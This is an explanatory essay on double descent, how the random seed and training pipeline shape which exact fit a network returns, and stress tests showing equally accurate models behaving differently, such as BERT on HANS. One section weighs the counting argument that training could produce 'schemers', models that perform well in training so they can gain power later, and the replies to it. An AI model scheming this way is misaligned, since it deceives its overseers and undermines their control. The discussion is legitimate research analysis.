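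A variation on the two-sensor example shows why noise makes predictions so much worse near the threshold. Suppose the sensors now differ slightly and the correct weights are (1, 1). The first training example has readings (1, 1) and the correct label, 2. The second has readings (1, 0.99) and should have the label 1.99, but someone recorded it as 2.09. With two examples and two weights, only the weights (11, −9) fit both labels exactly. On the input (1, 0), this predictor outputs 11 instead of 1. The examples differ by only 0.01 in the second reading, so the second weight has to change by 10 to fit a labelling error of 0.1.

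Suppose we now add a third feature that is unrelated to the target and is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second. There are now infinitely many exact fits, including (11, −9, 0). But the minimum-norm solution is about (1.00, 1.00, 0.10), which outputs 1.00 on the input (1, 0, 0). The third weight fits the labelling error, and the other two are almost exactly right.

With random data, the same difficulty arises whenever p is close to n. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, describe it using the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, which measure how much the examples vary in each direction. Near the threshold, some eigenvalues are tiny but not zero, and an exact fit needs very large weights in the corresponding directions. Gradient descent learns slowly in these directions, so the weights become very large only late in training.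 Stopping early or penalizing large weights can therefore remove the peak in test error.

Singh, Lucchi and colleagues extend this explanation to networks of ordinary width in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022). They estimate how the trained weights would change if one more training example were added, and use this to derive a lower bound on the test loss. The bound is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the solution. They argue from random matrix theory that this eigenvalue approaches zero at the threshold, so the bound diverges there. The derivation is approximate because it treats the effect of the extra example as a small first-order change. The main theorem covers only networks with a single output.

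### One exact fit can be less stable than infinitely many

In linear regression, the error and the sensitivity to noise are highest at p = n, where the exact fit is generically unique. At p = 2n there are infinitely many exact fits, but the minimum-norm rule returns one that is far less sensitive to noise. The number of exact fits is therefore not a measure of how unstable the returned one is, and the peak is not a sign that training has too many solutions to choose from, although people often read it that way.

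Whether the random seed matters is a further question. Suppose gradient descent starts from random weights with an average squared length of 1, instead of from zero. Training changes the weights only in the n directions that the examples cover, so whatever the initial weights contain in the other p − n directions stays in the final predictor, as the difference w1 − w2 did for the two sensors. At p = 2n, half of the initial squared length survives. This has the following consequences:

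| Setting | Exact fits | Effect of label noise | Squared distance between two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = n | One | Unlimited | 0 |
| p = 2n, zero start | Infinitely many | 0.20 | 0 |
| p = 2n, random start | Infinitely many | 0.20 | 1.0 |

In the last row, a single run has an average excess error of 0.70 + 0.50 = 1.20. Averaging many runs cancels their random leftovers and lowers the error to 0.70. At p = n, where the predictor is worst, every run that trains to the end reaches the same predictor, so the members of an ensemble would agree perfectly and averaging them would not reduce the error.

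In this model, the peak shows that the predictor depends heavily on the noise in the particular training labels. It isn't evidence that the seed determines the predictor. The second descent is evidence about the selection rule, since it occurs only because the rule selects a stable solution from a set that also contains very bad ones.

### How much of the peak comes from the seed?

In a neural network, the seed affects more than the starting point of a linear fit. The random-feature models that Dern and colleagues studied come a step closer to this while remaining simple enough to analyse. They compute

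f(x) = Σ a_i σ(w_i·x),

where σ is the activation function, w_i are the fixed random hidden weights and a_i are the trained output weights. When there are as many hidden units as training examples, each seed still has one exact fit, but different seeds have different hidden units and therefore different exact fits.

Adlam and Pennington calculated how much of the variance in these models comes from each source of randomness. Let P stand for the random hidden weights and D for the random training data. The variance of a prediction splits into three parts:

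- **V_P** is the variance between seeds that remains after averaging each seed's predictions over all possible datasets.
- **V_D** is the variance between datasets that remains after averaging over all seeds.
- **V_PD** is the rest, which depends on the combination of seed and dataset.

Two coins illustrate the third part, V_PD. Suppose one fair coin stands for the seed and another for the dataset, and the prediction is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Averaging over either coin gives 0 whichever way the other lands. This removes all the variance, so V_P and V_D are both 0 and V_PD is the full variance of 1.

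Adlam and Pennington found that V_PD is the part of the error that diverges at the interpolation threshold. Averaging over seeds, as a deep ensemble does, therefore removes the divergence, and so does averaging over resampled datasets (bagging). The bias, which is the error that would remain after averaging over both seeds and datasets, falls steadily as the model gets wider. Earlier studies had separated the sources of variance one at a time, and whether they attributed the peak to optimisation or to the sampling of the data depended on the order they used.

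They also split the data into inputs and label noise. Two interactions then diverge, one between the hidden weights and the inputs, and one among the hidden weights, the inputs and the noise. So label noise makes the peak worse, but in these models it isn't necessary for a peak.

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, analysed nearly the same model and concluded that the peak comes entirely from label noise and the random hidden weights. This sounds like a different answer, but it's mostly a matter of bookkeeping. They separated the sources in a fixed order, so their term for the hidden weights includes the interaction between those weights and the inputs. The bias and the variance due to sampling stay finite at the threshold and, without regularisation, are constant beyond it. Their derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical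 physics that isn't fully rigorous, but its predictions closely matched simulations with 200 input dimensions.

According to the same analysis, the average of predictors from infinitely many seeds has a constant test error beyond the threshold. A single model therefore improves as it grows past the threshold only because its variance falls, and an ensemble would remove that variance anyway. In these models, the second descent happens because predictors from different seeds and noisy labels become more alike, even as the number of exact fits grows.

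The linear peak and the random-feature peak can occur in the same model. In the triple-descent paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues kept the model's size fixed and increased the number of training examples. When the labels were very noisy, test error could peak twice, first when the number of examples matched the number of input dimensions and again when it matched the number of weights. Label noise alone causes the first peak, which ensembling can't suppress. The random hidden weights also contribute to the second, which ensembling or regularisation can suppress. The same two peaks appeared in three-layer networks trained to imitate another network. If ensembling removes a peak, that is evidence that the seed contributed to it, but the peak alone is not.

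Random-feature models never learn their hidden weights, so these decompositions may not carry over to ordinary networks. In 2022, Somepalli and colleagues studied trained image classifiers. They took planes through image space, each containing three images, mapped the class a network assigned to each point, and compared the maps of networks trained from different seeds. Very narrow networks produced similar maps from seed to seed, and so did very wide ones. Near the interpolation threshold, the maps broke up into many small regions that differed between seeds.

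This agrees with the theory, since the wide networks are more reproducible than those at the threshold even though they have far more exact fits. Wide networks from different seeds can still be different predictors. A slice can look much the same for two networks that disagree near the boundaries between classes, and Jordan's well-trained networks made different mistakes although their accuracy was almost identical. Reproducibility also doesn't guarantee quality, because narrow networks can agree while fitting the data poorly.

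### Single networks and Bayesian averages at the peak

If the peak depends on how training selects a solution, another method applied to the same data and architecture might avoid it. Wilson and Izmailov reported that their deep ensembles can avoid the peak. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) describes a similar test with a closer approximation to the Bayesian average. Cheng and Spiegel trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10, after replacing 20% or all of the training labels with random ones. At each width they trained eight networks by ordinary gradient descent and compared their average loss with the loss of a Bayesian ensemble.

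They built the ensemble with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each training step. In theory, a long enough chain of these steps spends time in each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. They ran eight chains at each width, saved the predicted probabilities at ten points late in each chain and averaged them all.

With 20% random labels, the loss of the single networks had a clear peak near the threshold, while the loss of the SGLD ensemble had none. The contrast was sharpest when all the labels were random. The images then contain no information about the labels, and the best possible predictor gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, for a loss of log 10, or about 2.303. At the peak, the average results were:

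| Predictor | Test loss with random labels |
|---|---|
| Single network | 8.659 |
| SGLD ensemble | 2.303 |
| Best possible | 2.303 |

A loss of 8.659 corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 0.02%. The single networks had memorised random labels and made unjustifiably confident predictions on new images. The ensemble used the same architecture and training labels, but its predictions stayed close to uniform. The data and model size therefore don't make a peak in the loss inevitable.

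Cheng and Spiegel support this interpretation with an upper bound on a trained network's excess loss. It is the sum of four terms:

1. the change in loss because the true distribution may lie outside anything the model can represent;
2. the worst-case cost of not knowing the right weights, which even the best possible method has to pay;
3. the extra cost of the chosen prior;
4. the extra cost of using one trained network instead of the Bayesian average.

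The second term can't fall when a model class expands to include more functions, so it can't explain the second descent. With fully random labels, the first term is zero because a network whose last-layer weights are all zero outputs exactly uniform probabilities. The large gap between the single networks and the ensemble then suggests that the fourth term contributes heavily to the peak. But Cheng and Spiegel didn't measure the second and third terms, and they don't claim that the fourth always dominates.

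The comparison also changes more than the number of networks, because the SGLD chains have a Gaussian prior and random noise at every step, while the single networks have neither, and no weight decay. Averaging networks from ordinary training is a fairer test of the seed's role, and it had a weaker effect. With 20% random labels, the peak in classification error disappeared only when Cheng and Spiegel averaged 32 or more networks. With fully random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak in the loss but did not remove it. So the seed accounts for part of the peak in these networks, but an ordinary deep ensemble of five or ten members may not remove it.

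The SGLD ensemble only approximates the Bayesian average. Doubling the length of the chains or halving the step size changed its loss by at most 0.019, compared with the gap of 6.356 at the peak. But with 20% random labels, these changes still moved an average of 7 to 12% of the predicted probability between classes, so Cheng and Spiegel don't claim that the chains had converged.

### Is the number of weights the right measure of size?

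Curth and colleagues object that the usual graphs of double descent combine two different ways of making a model larger. Their clearest example is Belkin and colleagues' experiment with decision trees. A tree splits the data into groups called leaves, and it can't have more leaves than there are training examples. Once a tree reached that limit, Belkin and colleagues could add parameters only by averaging several trees. The left part of their graph therefore shows single trees of increasing size, and the right part shows averages of more and more trees.

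Curth and colleagues varied the size and number of trees separately. Test error followed the familiar U shape, or an L shape, as tree size increased with the number of trees fixed. Adding more trees of a fixed size only lowered the error. They could move or remove the peak by changing the point at which they switched from using larger trees to adding more trees. The boosting experiment has the same structure, first adding rounds of boosting and then averaging more boosted models.

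For linear regression the switch is harder to see, because only the number of features seems to change. Curth and colleagues proved that the minimum-norm solution with p > n features is equivalent to a two-step procedure, which first combines the p features into n new ones without using the labels and then finds the unique exact fit in those n features. Adding features beyond the threshold therefore gives the first step more features to combine, while the number of quantities fitted to the labels stays at n. When Curth and colleagues varied the numbers of original and combined features independently, they could produce peaks in many places, including well beyond p = n, and second descents in models that never fit their training data exactly.

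"A U-turn on Double Descent" proposes an effective number of parameters as a better measure of complexity. Many models predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ s_i(x)·y_i, where s_i(x) is the weight on label y_i for input x. For a set of test inputs, the effective number of parameters is the average of Σ s_i(x)² multiplied by n, the number of training examples.

The sensor example shows how this measure differs from a count of weights. With two features, the prediction for the input (1, 0) is −99·y₁ + 100·y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the two training labels. The squares of the coefficients add up to 19,801, and multiplying by n = 2 gives 39,602 effective parameters at this input. With the third feature, the prediction for (1, 0, 0) is about 0.495·y₁ + 0.005·y₂, which gives about 0.5 effective parameters, so the model is far simpler by this measure even though it has one more weight.

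When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number of parameters, the double descent curves for trees, boosting and regression became U-shaped. This follows partly from how the effective number is defined. If the label noise has constant variance and the weights s_i don't depend on the labels, the noise variance of a prediction is that constant times Σ s_i(x)². The effective number then measures sensitivity to noise, so it's not surprising that error falls when sensitivity does.

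Curth and colleagues object to the claim that double descent overturns the classical trade-off between simplicity and fit. They don't dispute the measurements, and there are still infinitely many exact fits beyond p = n. They also limit their objection to models other than deep networks, and say it's an open question whether a similar hidden switch occurs when a network gets wider. But their objection weakens the common inference that a second descent means training had many exact fits to choose from, since a second descent can also occur in a model that never fits its training data exactly.

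### Equal test error with different weaknesses

Test error on data from the training distribution can fall a second time while predictors from different seeds still differ greatly. D'Amour and colleagues showed this with the random-feature model, using a linear target and the minimum-norm solution. They let the numbers of training examples n, hidden units N and input dimensions d grow in fixed proportion, and compared two models trained on the same data with independently drawn hidden weights.

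In this limit, the two models have indistinguishable error on inputs from the training distribution, but the functions they compute are nearly as close to orthogonal as that error allows. Two functions are orthogonal when the product of their outputs averages to zero over the inputs. Accurate predictors can't be fully orthogonal because both must resemble the target.

D'Amour and colleagues then looked for a distribution shift that would harm one model and spare the other:

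1. They chose one model, with hidden weights W₀, as the target.
2. From W₀ they calculated a fixed vector x₀, much shorter than a typical input.
3. They added x₀ to every test input and measured the error of the targeted model and of an independently drawn one.

The shift roughly tripled the targeted model's error and barely changed the other model's. Simulations with 80 input dimensions, averaged over 50 repetitions, agreed with the theory.

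This is much stronger evidence about the predictor than the double descent curve is, because it shows that a pipeline can return functions with equal held-out error that behave very differently under the same small shift. The functions differ because each seed produced different hidden weights. The starting point of gradient descent has no effect, since each model is the minimum-norm solution for its own hidden weights.

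However, D'Amour and colleagues chose this shift adversarially, calculating it from the hidden weights of the model they wanted to harm. There is no reason to expect a new camera or a new group of patients to shift the data in one seed's weak direction, so the analysis doesn't show how often natural shifts make equally accurate models perform differently. It also doesn't identify a safer seed, because every model that the minimum-norm rule returns has a weak direction, and retraining with a different seed only changes that direction.

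## If so many solutions fit the data, why do trained networks score alike?

A network can fit all its training data and still do badly on new examples, and researchers can produce such networks on purpose. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, did it in two stages:

1. They made altered copies of every training image by blanking out some of its pixels, gave each copy a random label, and trained a network to memorise them.
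2. Starting from the resulting weights, they trained on the original images with the correct labels.

They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version of gradient descent that estimates each step from a small batch of examples. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the test accuracies were:

| Training on the correct labels | From random weights | From weights that had memorised random labels |
|---|---|---|
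| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum (each step continues part of the last one) | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With randomly cropped and mirrored images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Every network in the table fitted the correct training labels almost perfectly, so the training data alone don't explain good held-out accuracy. Each accuracy figure is an average over five seeds, and even the networks that averaged 56% scored within a point or so of one another. So the similarity across seeds comes from the pipeline and doesn't show that exact fits in general are about equally good.

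Liu and colleagues argue that explicit additions to SGD, such as weight decay, let it escape bad solutions. From the bad starting point, SGD without these additions changed the weights only slightly, just enough to fit the new labels. But it reached 84.8% from random weights, so something else must keep ordinary training away from the worst fits.

### Does the optimiser prefer good solutions?

One possible explanation is the optimiser's implicit bias, its tendency to return some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. The minimum-norm solution in linear regression is the simplest case. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists others. With the logistic loss, a common loss for two-class problems, gradient descent moves towards a boundary with a large margin, one far from the training examples. Suppose one class has an example at 0 on a line and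 the other has one at 10. Any threshold between them fits both, but the large-margin threshold is 5. It would correctly classify a new example of the second class at 9.8, whereas a threshold of 9.9 would not.

Such results depend on the initial weights as well as the optimiser. In *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem*, Li and Goldenfeld (2026) found that in linear regression with more weights than examples and no weight decay, the initial weights affect the final error even when each step uses only a random subset of the examples.

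Another proposed bias is towards flat minima, where the loss stays low when the weights change a little. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) summarises the older idea that good solutions lie in flat valleys and bad ones in sharp ravines. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) describes the usual reasoning, which is that the test loss is a slightly shifted version of the training loss. For example, if the training loss near a minimum is w² and the test loss is the same curve shifted by 0.1, the test loss at the training minimum is 0.01, whereas the same shift of the sharper curve 100w² gives a test loss of 1.

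Rescaling a ReLU unit can make a minimum much sharper without changing the predictor, so flatness can't be the whole explanation. But training may never reach these rescaled copies, and flatness could still go with good test accuracy among the minima it does reach. The theory that SGD finds flat minima because its steps are noisy has a separate problem. In 2022, Geiping and colleagues showed that gradient descent on the whole training set, with explicit regularisation, can perform about as well as SGD.

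Flat minima also take up more room in weight space. A minimum twice as wide as another in each of 100 directions has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times the volume. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that sampling from the Bayesian posterior favours minima in proportion to their evidence, which depends on both width and depth. An optimiser might therefore end up in flat regions merely because they are large.

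### Do good solutions fill most of the fitting weight space?

According to the volume account, most of the weight settings that fit the data also generalise, so even an optimiser that picked one of them at random would usually return a good one. This could be true even though there are enormous numbers of bad fits, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose we draw weights at random until they fit all n training examples. Let V be the probability that random weights compute the right function. A function with an error rate above ε fits n independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Averaged over possible training sets, the volume of bad fits is therefore at most

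e^(−εn) / V

times the volume of good ones. Even if V is only 10⁻¹⁰⁰, 5,000 examples are enough to make fits with over 5% error less than a hundred-millionth as common as good ones.

The argument needs V not to become too small as the network grows. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that it doesn't when a small network can already explain the data. Suppose a layer of 1,000 units contains 10 units that do all the useful work. The 10,000 weights leading into those units have to be nearly right, including the ones that must be close to zero so that the idle units don't interfere. The other 990,000 weights in the layer can take almost any value. If the small network has width w and depth d, and the large one has width W and depth D, a random exact fit has an error rate of at most about

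wdWD / n,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Earlier proofs for deep networks allowed each weight only a fixed list of values, while this one covers continuous weights.

Madhow and Wang extend the result to training sets with some wrong labels, but the guarantee is weak in that case. If a share c of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error rate is about Wc, where W is the network's width. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound reaches about 100% when just one label in 1,000 is wrong.

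In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether training resembles random sampling. For each function, they compared the probability that SGD returns it with the probability that random weights compute it, given that those weights fit the training data. They estimated the first probability by training between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment on two-class tasks, such as classifying images of digits or clothing. They estimated the second with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The probability under random sampling varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude and was highest for simple functions with low error. Because the two probabilities were strongly correlated, Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD is not the main source of the bias toward such functions.

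Correlation over such a huge range is a weak test, though, because two probabilities that differ by a factor of ten look close on that scale. Differences of this size could still change average accuracy noticeably. Mingard and colleagues allow for "second order" effects of the optimiser and its settings.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested the account more directly in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) by replacing the optimiser with guessing. They drew every weight of a small convolutional network uniformly between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network classified every training image correctly. This works only for tiny problems, because even 16 images with two possible labels can be labelled in 65,536 ways, so they used 2 to 32 training images from two classes. With over 10,000 weights, the network could fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, but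 the guessed networks generalised about as well as SGD-trained networks with the same loss.

Chiang and colleagues compared networks with the same loss. They note in their slides on the work that SGD would do much better without this matching, since most guessed networks have a higher loss. They calculated the loss after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard size, because otherwise a network that is already right can lower its loss just by enlarging its weights.

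Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem with the comparison. They trained or guessed 2,000 networks for each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 82.8% |
| SGD, initial weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard initial weights | 96.3% |

Initial weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large for this network. They produce large outputs, so once the labels are right, the loss is already close to zero and SGD almost stops, even if the boundary passes very near some training images. With standard initial weights, SGD continues and finds a larger margin. The size of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because rescaling a whole layer doesn't change this network's labels. Peleg and Hein also used guessed networks as starting points for SGD, and training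 improved nearly all of them, even though they already fitted the data.

Widening the network improved SGD but left guessing about the same. Making it deeper hurt guessing and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser and the harm from depth to the architecture, though they don't claim that depth is harmful when there is plenty of data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) gives proofs for matrix factorisation, a simpler model that writes one matrix as a product of several. There, guessing deteriorates to chance level as the width grows but improves with depth. The effect of depth therefore depends on the problem. Neither study found that extra width makes guessing catch up with gradient descent.

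These results rule out the strong form of the volume account, in which the optimiser hardly matters, but a weaker form survives. Guessing between two digits at random would give 50% accuracy, and randomly drawn networks that fit the training images exactly got 82.8%, so much of the accuracy comes from the architecture before any optimiser is involved. Sixteen images are also a hard test for the account, because its advantage grows with the number of training examples. A function with 5% error has a 44% chance of fitting 16 examples but almost no chance of fitting 5,000, which is too many for the guessing experiment.

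### How much of the initial bias survives training?

Das and colleagues' experiments on the size of the initial weights are also evidence against the untrained network's bias being the whole explanation. Their networks contain normalisation layers, which largely cancel changes in overall weight size. Enlarging the initial weights therefore has little effect on the labels an untrained network gives, but it lowered test accuracy by 26.5 points under plain SGD with a low learning rate. Extending training to 5,000 epochs left this drop almost unchanged. With Adam, AdamW and Muon at the same learning rate, the drop was only 4 to 5 points.

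Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of how much a network's starting point still affects it. For weight decay, the right measure is the decay strength multiplied by the sum of the learning rates at every step, because each step shrinks the existing weights by a small percentage and these reductions compound. In one run, with a decay strength of 0.01 and a learning rate that fell from 0.01 to zero over 300 epochs, this shrinkage alone would reduce the direct contribution of the initial weights to well under 1%. The accuracy gap fell to 0.3 points.

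So the bias that matters in practice comes from the whole training pipeline. That bias can be strong enough to give networks similar scores while their individual predictions still depend on the random seed, as they did in Jordan's networks.

### Soft inductive bias

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a more general account that applies whether the bias comes from the architecture or the optimiser. He distinguishes hard biases, which forbid some solutions, as when a statistician allows only straight lines, from soft biases, which allow every solution but prefer some. He illustrates a soft bias with a polynomial of degree 150 and a penalty that increases with the power of each term. This model fits simple data with a simple curve and complicated data with a complicated one, so it can generalise when the data have structure even though it can also fit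 pure noise.

A standard bound makes the idea precise. Before seeing the data, assign each possible predictor h a prior probability P(h), with higher values for simpler predictors. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[ (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n ],

where test error means the expected error on new examples from the same distribution. If a predictor has a description of 500 bits, we can set P(h) = 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. With 50,000 training examples, no training errors and δ = 1%, its test error is at most about 6%. For a description of 5,000 bits, the limit is about 19%. The number of other predictors that the network could have computed doesn't appear in the bound at all.

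The bound explains why a simple predictor that fits the data will generalise, but not why training returns a simple one. The networks of Liu and colleagues illustrate this gap, since the same architecture and data gave 84.8% or 56.0% depending on where SGD started. Wilson's account is best understood as describing what a successful bias has to achieve. We still need experiments to find out which parts of a pipeline supply that bias.

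### Arguments that count solutions

If the training pipeline is much more likely to produce some solutions than others, the number of solutions of each kind is a poor guide to which kind it will produce. This matters for a debate about the goals that advanced AI systems might learn.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith discusses whether training could produce a "schemer", a model that performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. His counting argument runs roughly as follows:

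1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to perform well in training.
2. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good performance in training would help it gain the power to pursue that goal later.
3. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers among the models that perform well.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

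Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version, which is only that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial probability unless we have a reason to think training won't produce one.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. A two-class task with 100 test images has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible labellings, and only about 80 million of those contain five mistakes or fewer. If each labelling were equally likely, a network would almost never reach 95% accuracy, but in practice networks often do. A count of solutions is therefore uninformative unless we also know how likely training is to produce each one. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is very low, perhaps 0.1%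 or less.

Their objection succeeds against the strict version of the argument. Mingard and colleagues found that the probabilities of different functions varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, which makes it hard to defend any assumption that they are equal. The objection also weakens the hazy version, because "many ways" should raise our estimate only if their combined probability is appreciable. But rejecting an argument for scheming isn't evidence that scheming is improbable, so the figure of 0.1% needs separate support.

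Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that we should count programs or weight settings, not functions. Simple functions then count for more because more settings compute them, and the absurd conclusion about generalisation no longer follows. This is an improvement, but the argument now depends on volume in weight space. To use it, we would need to know how much of the volume that fits the training data belongs to schemers, and how far the optimiser departs from sampling in proportion to volume. Nobody has measured either for the goals of a large model.

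Hubinger had already connected inductive bias to double descent in 2019, arguing that the second descent shows a network's biases still matter after it has fitted the training data. On his account, a larger model has more exact fits available, so the bias can select a better one. Linear regression supports part of this, since the minimum-norm rule has only one exact fit to select at the interpolation threshold. But Curth and colleagues produced second descents without exact fits, so the curve alone can't establish the mechanism. Even where Hubinger is right, a falling test error shows only that the bias favours functions that do well on held-out data.

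That is also the main weakness in the analogy between schemers and overfitted networks. An overfitted network fails on held-out examples, whereas a schemer would, by definition, do well on them as long as good performance served its goal. The success of ordinary generalisation is therefore strong evidence against overfitting but much weaker evidence against scheming.

In the volume calculation, the factor e^(−εn) penalises a function for its errors on the training distribution. If two functions are both right on that distribution but differ elsewhere, it penalises neither, and their relative volume stays the same however many examples we add. Any preference between them has to come from the architecture and the optimiser. A preference for simplicity or a large margin might favour the function we want, but we can't confirm that from the held-out data.

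The other accounts have the same limit. Wilson's bound covers only new examples from the training distribution. The flat-minimum argument assumes that the loss shifts only slightly, so it gives no guarantee when a new camera changes every image. Mingard and colleagues treat two networks as the same function if they give the same labels on a chosen test set, so their probabilities can't distinguish predictors that differ only on other inputs.

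## When do equally accurate predictors behave differently in deployment?

Deployment instability is the failure in which predictors from one pipeline have equal held-out accuracy but behave materially differently in use. Held-out data can't reveal it, so D'Amour and colleagues looked for it with a simple protocol:

1. Retrain a model several times, changing only something that shouldn't matter, usually the random seed.
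2. Check that the resulting predictors have nearly equal held-out performance.
3. Compare them on stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to probe behaviour that held-out accuracy doesn't measure.

The first step produces a deep ensemble, but its members are compared instead of averaged. Some stress tests divide ordinary test data into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compare accuracy between them. Some use data from another source, such as a new camera. Others change one detail of an input, such as the gender of a pronoun, and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

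D'Amour and colleagues measure how much the predictors vary and check whether the differences are systematic. They also check whether held-out accuracy predicts the stress-test score. If it did, ordinary testing would be enough to find the predictors that do best on the stress test.

Like any small ensemble, a few retrained models can miss rare outcomes, so the protocol can detect instability but can't measure its full extent.

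### Sentences that share their words

The clearest early case comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model (trained it further on a specific task) 100 separate times, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small output layer.

The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The training data came from MNLI, a large collection of such pairs. A model can do well on MNLI by answering "entails" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This crude rule fails on the pair "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". HANS, a separate set of sentence pairs, includes many examples built to make such rules fail.

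The 100 models were nearly identical on held-out MNLI pairs but far apart on HANS. In the HANS examples below, the first sentence never entails the second:

| Test | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
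| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The standard deviation is 17 percentage points in the first HANS row, but at most about a quarter of a point under distribution shift in Jordan's ImageNet experiment. The two experiments differ in their models, tasks and tests. Each HANS row contains only examples on which the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer, so a model's score depends on how much it relies on that rule. A collection of drawings tests many cues at once, so differences between seeds can cancel out.

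The models also agreed closely on individual held-out examples. On average, two of them disagreed on only 6.9% of the MNLI pairs, less than half their error rate of about 16%. All 100 models got the same 526 of the 9,815 pairs wrong. Jiang and colleagues had found that disagreement and error were nearly equal for image classifiers trained from scratch, so these models were unusually alike by that standard. Models can therefore be equally accurate and agree closely on held-out inputs, yet behave very differently elsewhere.

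Earlier studies had found similar variation, but on artificial tasks. In one by Weber and colleagues, which McCoy and colleagues cite, 50 networks all scored above 99% on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on one unfamiliar set ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. The researchers in those studies had deliberately made the training data ambiguous by leaving out certain kinds of example, whereas nobody had designed MNLI to be ambiguous in this way.

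McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that training is equally likely to reach. This is a conjecture, since they didn't examine the loss landscape. They also guess that the models would vary even more if pretraining were repeated.

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the larger version of BERT five times from different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MNLI. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on held-out pairs from the same genres of text as the training data. Their scores varied much more on HANS and on most of a second group of tests, which added spelling errors, irrelevant phrases or numerical reasoning. The rank correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07, so choosing the model with the highest MNLI accuracy would hardly help on HANS. The correlation was higher for the spelling-error test, at about 0.4.

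They measured the influence of the pretraining seed with an F statistic, which is about 1 when that seed makes no difference. It was 4.95 for HANS and 25.11 for one of the spelling tests. If F is the usual ratio for groups of 20, the pretraining seed accounts for r/(1 + r) of the variance, where r = (F − 1)/20. That is about a sixth for HANS and just over half for the spelling test. These estimates are rough because there were only five pretraining seeds. They support the guess that pretraining adds variation, but most of the variation on HANS still comes from fine-tuning.

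A model that did well on one stress test didn't generally do well on the others. The correlations between HANS and the other tests ranged from −0.1 to 0.2. As with Jordan's image classifiers, there is no single "robust" seed to look for.

The five BERT copies also differed in how they handled gender. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned them to rate how similar two sentences are. They then compared each model's rating for pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating when "a man" replaced "a woman". For each model, they calculated the correlation between this gap and the share of women in each profession in the United States. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, although all of them did about equally well on the ordinary similarity task.

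On a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5% across seeds, but the corresponding gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed altered the correlation about as much as changing the type of model. A model doesn't need a strong gender association to be accurate on this task, because models with a weaker one did about as well.

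### A new camera and a new population

The retinal case is closer to a real deployment. The model detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. One intended use is in clinics with few specialists, which may not have the cameras that supplied the training images. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies from different initial weights, using images from American and Indian patients, and tested them on images from a type of camera not used in training.

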